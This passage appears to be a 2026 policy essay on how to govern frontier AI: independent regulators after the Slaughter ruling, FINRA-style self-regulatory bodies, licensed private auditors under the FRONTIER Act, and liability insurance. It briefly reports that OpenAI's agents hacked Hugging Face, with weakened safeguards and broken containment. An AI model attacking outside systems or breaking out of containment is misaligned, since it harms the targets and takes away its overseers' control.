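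A failed attempt to make an AI regulator independent could be worse than no attempt. When the Court finds protection from dismissal unconstitutional, it usually removes the protection and leaves the rest of the agency in place. Congress might create a powerful AI regulator because it trusted the regulator's independence, only for a court to give the president control of it. The president could then order withdrawals like the one Anthropic faced in June 2026, but under a law written to authorize such orders.

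Legislators can still limit a president in other ways. They can require the agency to publish its evidence, give companies a right to appeal, and demand written reasons for overruling the staff. A new agency head would have to follow these rules too.

States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* is about the president's powers. California's constitution, for example, gives members of its utilities commission staggered six-year terms. Legislators need a two-thirds vote to remove a member, and can do so only for misconduct or incompetence. A state could set up an AI regulator with similar protections, though Congress could preempt its rules.

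### The Medicare board that never met

Even when Congress creates an independent body, politicians may never let it start work. In 2008 Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, proposed a health board modeled on the Federal Reserve. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a narrower body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, to control Medicare's costs.

Under the law, the board would have 15 appointed members serving staggered six-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. Its proposals would take effect unless Congress acted, normally by passing other savings of the same size.

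Congress even tried to make the board hard to abolish. The law set out a special repeal procedure that legislators could begin only at the start of 2017 and that required the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, but opponents called it a "death panel". Doctors and hospitals campaigned against it because it could cut their pay, and some Democrats joined them. Neither President Obama nor President Trump nominated any members. Medicare spending grew slowly enough that the forecasts never required any savings, so few people noticed that the board was empty. In February 2018 Congress repealed it in an ordinary budget bill, without using the special procedure.

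The board had a narrow mandate and a numerical target, which an AI regulator would lack. But it had no record of success and few supporters, while its opponents knew exactly what they could lose. An AI regulator would be in a similar position until it did something voters valued.

The Affordable Care Act would have required the health secretary to propose savings if they were needed while the board was empty. An AI law could use the same fallback to keep vacancies from stopping the work, but the president could dismiss the secretary at any time.

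### Public AI bodies in Europe and Britain

Governments outside the United States could create an independent AI regulator without being constrained by *Slaughter*. So far, though, the best-known public AI bodies are part of ordinary government departments.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission's technology department. It is not a separate legal entity, and the Commission makes the formal decisions on penalties. The Commission is independent of national governments by treaty, but it also promotes Europe's AI industry and proposes changes to the law it enforces. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk systems. By contrast, the treaty that protects the European Central Bank can change only if every EU country agrees.

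The EU could move the AI Office into a separate agency, but that agency's discretion would be limited. Since 1958 the EU's highest court has restricted how much discretion the Commission can pass to bodies that the treaties don't mention. But the court has enforced independence where EU law requires it. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, but no statute gives it power to demand access to them or to block a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security. A few months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

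Parliament could make the British institute independent through an ordinary act, just as a 1998 act gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. The government sets the bank's inflation target, and the bank decides how to meet it. A later Parliament could repeal either law.

### Should unelected experts decide?

Others have proposed similar bodies for policies with the same commitment problem. In 2003 the economists Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash argued that governments might promise high carbon prices to encourage investment in clean energy, then lower them once companies had invested. They suggested letting an independent agency decide instead. A 2007 US climate bill, which never became law, would have created a board modeled partly on the Federal Reserve to oversee a market in carbon permits.

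Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body license advanced AI models. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss that body's leaders at will. Also in 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international board modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers and finance officials to watch for threats to the financial system. The proposed board would coordinate governments rather than replace their judgment.

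The main democratic objection is that voters can't remove the people making the decisions. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court argued that when many people share power, voters don't know whom to blame. It added that officials the president can't dismiss often become more dependent on Congress. An AI regulator's decisions could also have enormous consequences. Delaying a medical model might lead to preventable deaths, and stopping the leading American developer might change the balance of power with China.

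Defenders reply that voters have long-term interests that elections serve badly. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made this argument in *Cook*, citing former Treasury secretaries who warned that politicians tend to favor short-term growth over stable prices. Defenders also see delegation itself as a democratic decision, because elected legislators can still choose the goal, require public explanations and change the law if they dislike the results.

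The case for making an AI regulator independent is stronger for some decisions than for others. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to independent agencies only when they can state a clear goal, the public's preferences are fairly stable, and the agency won't make major choices about values or about who gains and loses. Delegation is attractive in AI policy because governments have trouble keeping long-term commitments, but deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept in return for better medicines or military strength meets none of Tucker's three conditions.

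Finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon comes much closer to meeting the conditions for central bank-style independence. Britain already separates independent advice from political decisions in climate policy. Under a 2008 law, the independent Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions, but ministers and Parliament set them. If ministers choose a different limit, they must publish their reasons.

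## Could an industry body regulate frontier AI under government supervision?

After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of any federal agency that makes and enforces rules for AI developers, but not the directors of a private organization. This is one reason some people want frontier AI to have a self-regulatory organization (SRO), through which an industry polices itself under a government agency's supervision. In 2026 Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive and the US Treasury secretary backed versions of the idea. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

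### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but brokerage firms must join it before they can trade securities for customers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,000 firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

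FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise staff, keep records and prevent fraud. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them, and it requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

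FINRA's staff inspect brokers and investigate complaints. If they find that a broker has cheated customers, FINRA can fine the broker, order repayment, or bar them from the industry for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Congress has approved similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Thomas's design for AI

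Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate, proposed an AI version in April 2026 and worked out the details in July. Every developer above his threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to join, and he expects this to cover perhaps a dozen companies. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because existing members could gain by setting it to hurt rivals. The agency could also designate a company that had structured itself to stay just outside the threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

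In April, Thomas wanted to give each member company a seat on the board. By July he preferred that the members elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single company could push through rules that suited it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Terms would be staggered and longer than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

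A new governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas thinks this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects. But on a board of FINRA's size, any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate, so someone known for being tough on developers might never get a seat.

Technical staff at the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would draft the rules. Since the members might write one adequate set of rules and then stop, the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular danger by a deadline. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself. The agency that oversees the electricity grid's SRO can demand a rule but can't impose consequences for a poor one, while the SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. Thomas's proposal would give the AI supervisor both powers.

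Developers would have to pass safety tests before deploying a model, even internally. Separate enforcement staff would audit the whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would try to settle disputes by getting the developer to fix the problem. The SRO would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and the supervisor would normally handle large fines and the suspension of released models. Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each would want its rivals inspected.

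Testing this good would be expensive. Thomas assumes a good AI engineer would be paid roughly $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for a civil servant. A levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute, would pay for the testing. This would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer than membership fees would, though Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

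### Where the independence would come from

Thomas argues that *Slaughter* changed the case for an SRO because a president can now dismiss the leaders of nearly any agency. The supervisor's formal independence no longer matters much, so the protection has to come from the SRO's private board. A new president could replace the head of the supervising agency on the first day, but the SRO would keep the same governors and staff, whose salaries Congress doesn't control.

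The president would still have considerable influence. The SRO would need the supervisor's approval for every new rule and for its yearly budget. The supervisor would also hear appeals and could veto new governors. If governors served staggered six-year terms, two-thirds of the seats would come up during one presidential term. The president couldn't choose the replacements, but the supervisor could keep vetoing candidates until it got one it liked. A statute could reduce this pressure by letting governors stay until their successors took office.

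Thomas would limit what the supervisor could change, require it to give reasons, and let courts review its decisions. These limits would help most against a president who wanted to use the SRO to punish a particular company. They would help less if the president wanted weak rules, because the supervisor could find reasons to reject strict ones.

The choice of supervisor matters too. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which has the most relevant expertise. But according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

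### The proposals of 2026

Google became the first large developer to adopt the idea in June, when it proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) with industry funding and federal oversight. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* lists FINRA, the electricity grid's SRO, state bar associations and the American Medical Association as precedents. These bodies have very different powers, since FINRA can end a broker's career but doctors don't have to join the American Medical Association to practice medicine. Google's version seems to be on the weaker side, because *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

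Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14. Under *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis), developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The industry body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

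Hassabis would let the standards body decide which models count as frontier models. Thomas would give that decision to the supervisor, for fear that the body would act in its own interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and even David Sacks, who has generally opposed AI regulation, saw merit in it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory.

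Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run. Thomas objects that the SEC, though it knows how to supervise an SRO, lacks the experts and security clearances to judge tests for biological or cyber weapons.

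Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO. By late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee to read the results. The accord says it may later make sense to write these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the effort. Although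 the accord uses some of the language of an SRO, it includes almost none of an SRO's powers. No company has to join, and nobody can fine a company that violates the accord.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. *Trump Launches Super Intelligence Force* (The Patriot KEIB AM 1150, 2026) gives its purpose as keeping the United States ahead in AI. The Force's leader, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows FINRA's system well. It is unclear whether the Force has done anything with the SRO proposals. As of early December, Congress has not passed the statute that a compulsory SRO would need, and the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed auditors instead.

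### A regulator modeled on aviation

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker can't sell a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies it, and the FAA can ground the planes later if they prove unsafe. Amodei wants mandatory testing and auditing for frontier models, and an agency that can block or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants the agency to have that power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews.

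Sacks compared this to a DMV, the state office where Americans wait in line for driving licenses (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Slowness is a fair worry, but aviation shows that a public regulator may rely on industry anyway. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work because they know the aircraft best. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

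An aviation-style agency would also be easier for a president to misuse. Amodei published his proposal on June 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Officials could do less on their own initiative with an SRO, but the public would have to trust a body that the industry pays for.

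The two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Hassabis's framework "excellent", and both sides want outsiders to test models before release.

### Would the members capture it?

FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label the riskiest firms as "restricted". Kahn reports that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers identified at least 13 that it thought qualified.

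An older scandal is more worrying. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers, who then quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for many popular shares. The gap between the buying and selling price of those shares was therefore almost always at least a quarter of a dollar, which the dealers kept at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the SRO responsible for these dealers, had not stopped the practice. The SEC later made the SRO put more members of the public on its boards.

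Thomas points to such reforms as evidence that supervision can repair an SRO, and notes that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. He thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. But they could also agree among themselves more easily, and each would be powerful enough to cause the SRO trouble.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to banks' payments to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that developers pay for shared testing equipment, but that only outside money pay for defining "safe". It warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a major target for spies.

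Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also draws on financial crises. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he accepts that SROs could have a narrow role but not that they could replace public regulation. He worries about rules that protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas's design would give a public agency the final say, which answers part of this criticism. But the criticism applies fully if that agency is weak, and an SRO would be most useful when government is weak.

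Thomas doubts that rules would do much to keep out new competitors, since anyone who can spend billions of dollars training a model can afford the tests. But some rules would exclude companies regardless of their budget. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw a released model would rule out publishing its weights. Such a rule might be sensible for safety, but it would also benefit companies that never publish their weights. Thomas would leave the rules on open-weight models to the supervisor, which avoids the worst of this conflict of interest.

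### Can a private body hold this much power?

American courts let private organizations help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control of them, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

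In 2022 a federal appeals court held that horse racing's new SRO was unconstitutional because its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission, couldn't rewrite its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. The change strengthened the legal case for the SRO by giving more control to officials whom the president can now dismiss under *Slaughter*.

A separate objection concerns who appoints the board. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a pending case. If courts accepted it, FINRA would be unlawful in its present form, and so would an AI regulator that copied it.

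In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled on a private nonprofit corporation that Congress had created to oversee companies' auditors. The SEC appointed the corporation's board. The parties agreed that the board members were federal officers, and the Court struck down the rule that the SEC needed a good reason to dismiss them. FINRA's position is stronger because the government doesn't appoint its governors. But Thomas's SRO would need a first board, and he suggests that the statute name the first independent governors or let a committee that includes politicians choose them. Either method would make the board look more like part of the government, and so more vulnerable to the president's power of dismissal.

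### How the SEC took over

An AI SRO that began with a lot of freedom might later lose it. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how this happened in finance. The 1934 law that created the SEC left stock exchanges largely in charge of themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" in the hope that nobody would need it. The exchanges' failures weakened that arrangement. In 1975 Congress made more of their rules and punishments subject to SEC review and let the SEC change those rules itself. The SEC also learned to use informal pressure to get what it wanted.

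Frazier considers some of this justified, because expelling a firm from its industry is a serious use of public power. But he sees a dilemma, because loose government control lets a private body hold power without answering to the public, while tight control gives the SRO the delays it was supposed to avoid.

The change in finance took about 40 years. Because AI technology moves so fast, an AI SRO might be worth having even if it kept its freedom for only five years. However, courts now expect close supervision from the beginning, so it would probably start with a level of supervision much nearer to FINRA's today.

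Frazier would instead create several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. They would test and audit, but only the government could block a model. This design is easier to defend in court, and one captured body would do less damage. But it doesn't reduce the president's influence, because the president can dismiss the heads of those agencies too.

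### What an SRO needs from government

Congress would have to pass a long statute that creates or names a supervisor, makes membership compulsory, gives the rules legal force and exempts safety cooperation from antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on such bodies. Thomas thinks a voluntary version could start sooner. The president could sponsor an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust suits, and agencies could refuse to buy models that don't meet the agreement's standards. But a developer could leave whenever the rules became inconvenient.

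Once the SRO existed, it could hire, test and inspect without yearly funding from Congress. It would still need the supervisor to approve new rules, so if the supervisor had no staff, the old rules would stay in force even as AI advanced. Securities law deals with this by treating a proposed rule as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. An AI statute could do the same, although a developer might argue in court that approval by default isn't real government control.

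Officials would also have to avoid interfering with the SRO's technical judgments. Even then, they could bypass the SRO, since its certificate would not have prevented the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

Congress could abolish the SRO by an ordinary vote. Developers might resist if the SRO had given them one national standard and protection from antitrust suits, and their opposition would make repeal politically harder than leaving an ordinary agency's posts empty. But a president could weaken the SRO without repeal by appointing a supervisor who rejected its strictest rules and overturned its penalties on appeal.

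## Can licensed private auditors replace government inspectors?

AI developers could choose among competing private auditors licensed by the government instead of joining one industry-wide body. American bills usually call these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs rather than government inspectors would audit the largest AI companies.

### Regulatory markets

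The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which.

For self-driving cars, for example, a government might set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. One private regulator might require simulated crashes, while another monitors cars on the road. If monitoring were cheaper and just as safe, carmakers would switch to the second regulator and the first would have to improve. Officials would mainly count deaths and withdraw the license of any regulator whose carmakers exceeded the limit. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods than a legislature or agency would invent.

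A government can't judge private regulators by counting catastrophes, because it can't wait to see which regulator's clients cause one. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that accepted certification from a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A developer that didn't fear those lawsuits would have little reason to join.

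According to Weil, a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. California's SB 813 originally followed this model, but legislators removed its liability shield. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers. However, it hoped to become one of California's certifiers.

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Weil reports that a law it enacted in spring 2026 lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. A certificate will help a company defend itself in court, but an injured person could still sue the company and win. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

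### The auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make auditing compulsory and give developers no liability shield in return. The bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website sets up two kinds of audit:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
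| Auditor | Any competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | The developer and the department at the same time |

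Very large developers would need both audits. The second is closer to a regulatory market, because the government sets the goal and each IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for a license. The goal is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An IVO would have much less power than one of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. It could recommend fixes but not order them, and only the Commerce secretary could suspend a model. After a recommendation, the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. If the IVO learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days.

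OpenAI supports the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

But the bill has made little progress. It went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan (2026), in *US HB9925*), and as of early December neither has voted on it. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are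 ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. She will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### When a company pays its own auditor

The main objection to IVOs is that each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that finds serious problems might lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor paid a flat fee still wants to be rehired. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department.

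Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning against letting companies pay their own auditors. Investors once paid these agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

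The consequences were worse before the 2008 financial crisis. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) examined 916 securities built from pools of debt and found that a leading credit rating agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of a security than its own model supported. The securities that benefited most from these adjustments were later downgraded the most.

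Competition made ratings less accurate in at least one large market, credit rating. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

Competition can also favor stricter auditors. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found in 2012 that when Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, a business A.M. Best had dominated, it demanded more than Best did for a similar grade. Strong insurers wanted a grade that weaker ones couldn't get. A careful AI developer might likewise pay for a strict auditor to impress its customers. This is less likely if approval from any licensed auditor brings the same legal benefit, or if the main danger is to people who aren't customers.

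Weil makes a similar point about Underwriters Laboratories, which advocates of IVOs often cite because manufacturers pay it to test their products. He argues that its tests stay rigorous because the people who buy a lamp are usually the people it might electrocute, so they want a label they can trust. A company that uses an AI model has much less reason to care whether the model might attack someone else's network.

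### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they conducted with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants.

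About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers secretly remeasured the pollution at a random sample of the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

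Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than differences between auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

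The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Plant owners also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator could close their plants or cut off the electricity. An AI audit that led only to recommendations might have less effect.

Pollution is also easier to check than catastrophic risk. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading, and someone could rerun an AI auditor's test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. But two honest experts could disagree completely about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an auditor who was too lenient on that question would be hard to catch.

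### Taking the choice away from developers

Random assignment would be simple to add to the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could assign an IVO to each developer for two or three years, so that the IVO wouldn't lose its contract over a harsh report. But the developer could still offer the IVO other work. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other services. An assignment system would therefore need to ban side contracts, and probably require a waiting period before an IVO's staff could take jobs at the developer.

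Paying auditors from a common pool would remove the developer's control over their fees. But whoever ran the pool would have to set those fees, and developers would have reason to lobby for low ones. If fees were too low, auditors would do superficial work. Unless auditors were assigned at random, developers could also still pick the most lenient one.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to have a board, rather than issuers, choose the credit rating agencies for the kinds of securities at the center of the financial crisis. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the problem first. The commission published its study in December 2012 and never created an assignment system, so issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. If Congress wants random assignment for AI auditors, it would do better to write it into the statute than to leave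 the decision to an agency.

### Threatening the license

Proponents would revoke the license of an auditor that is too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation if models that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. Because the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits and sets no fines for them, losing the license would be their main penalty.

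How well this works depends on how many clients the auditor has. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and a client that receives a bad report always leaves. A strict report costs the IVO *1/n* of its income. A lenient one costs it everything if officials notice, which happens with probability *q*. The IVO therefore does better by being strict only if:

*q > 1/n*

An IVO with ten clients will be strict if officials catch more than 10% of lenient reports. An IVO with one client has nothing to lose by being lenient, because a strict report would cost it all its income anyway.

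Only about five developers would need a licensed auditor. If five auditors competed for them, each would have one client on average, and the threat of losing a license would hardly deter lenient reports. If one auditor served all five, catching slightly more than a fifth of its lenient reports would be enough to deter them, and no developer could switch to an easier auditor. But this would eliminate the competition that was supposed to improve auditing methods. Assigning auditors to developers at random would keep several auditors in business without letting developers punish strict ones by leaving.

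Officials may also be unwilling to carry out a threat to revoke a license when there are few auditors. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG, one of the four, to trial for selling illegal tax shelters, although it admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million. Many observers thought prosecutors were afraid of destroying another firm. If only two IVOs were licensed, an official who revoked one license might leave several developers without a legal auditor.

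Rewarding auditors only for finding problems could also backfire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modeled regulatory markets mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warned that developers would adapt to how closely auditors checked them, leaving auditors with little reward for inventing better tests. They recommended that governments pay private regulators routinely and withhold payment from those that miss problems they should have caught.

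### Weil's alternative

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurer do the checking. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to run the tests. It could insist on safety improvements before continuing coverage. It would also reassess the developer before a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights.

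In the earlier worked example, the insurer covers $40 billion of damage, and a precaution cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the insurer wrongly believes the developer has taken the precaution, it undercharges by $0.4 billion a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would lose nothing unless officials noticed.

The insurer's incentive shrinks if it can't cover the full loss. An insurer with $5 billion would lose at most that much in the accident, so the same mistake would cost it only $50 million a year on average. Weil accepts that for the most extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

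He argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. The failures he lists in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, weakened safeguards and broken containment, could also lead to something far worse. His argument is plausible for containment and security, but less so for a danger that causes no small accidents first. Insurers' mixed record in other industries is another reason for caution.

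Weil says Congress could adopt his plan by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. Congress would also have to deal with the shortage of coverage.

### Would a government that could police auditors need them?

Weil has a more basic objection to IVOs. To keep them honest, a public body would need enough expertise to question their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If a government could create such a body, he argues, it would have much less reason to hire private auditors.

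The point about expertise seems too strong, because checking someone's work usually takes fewer people than doing it. In Gujarat, remeasuring a sample of plants helped make all the auditors more honest. An office with 20 good engineers might be able to rerun a tenth of the IVOs' tests, even if it could never inspect every developer itself. The FRONTIER Act would allow something like this by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding.

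Sending government inspectors more often isn't clearly better either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and her colleagues, describes an experiment in which some of the Gujarat plants, again chosen at random, received more than twice as many official inspections. The extra inspections did little to reduce average pollution, mainly because the regulator was already sending its inspectors to the plants it suspected most.

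Weil's argument about independence is stronger. A small office can check a sample of audits, but it can't do much if its superiors don't want to know the results. The FRONTIER Act gives this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions, then gives it many duties, several due within 180 days. The June draft had assigned licensing to the director of CAISI, the department's existing testing office, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

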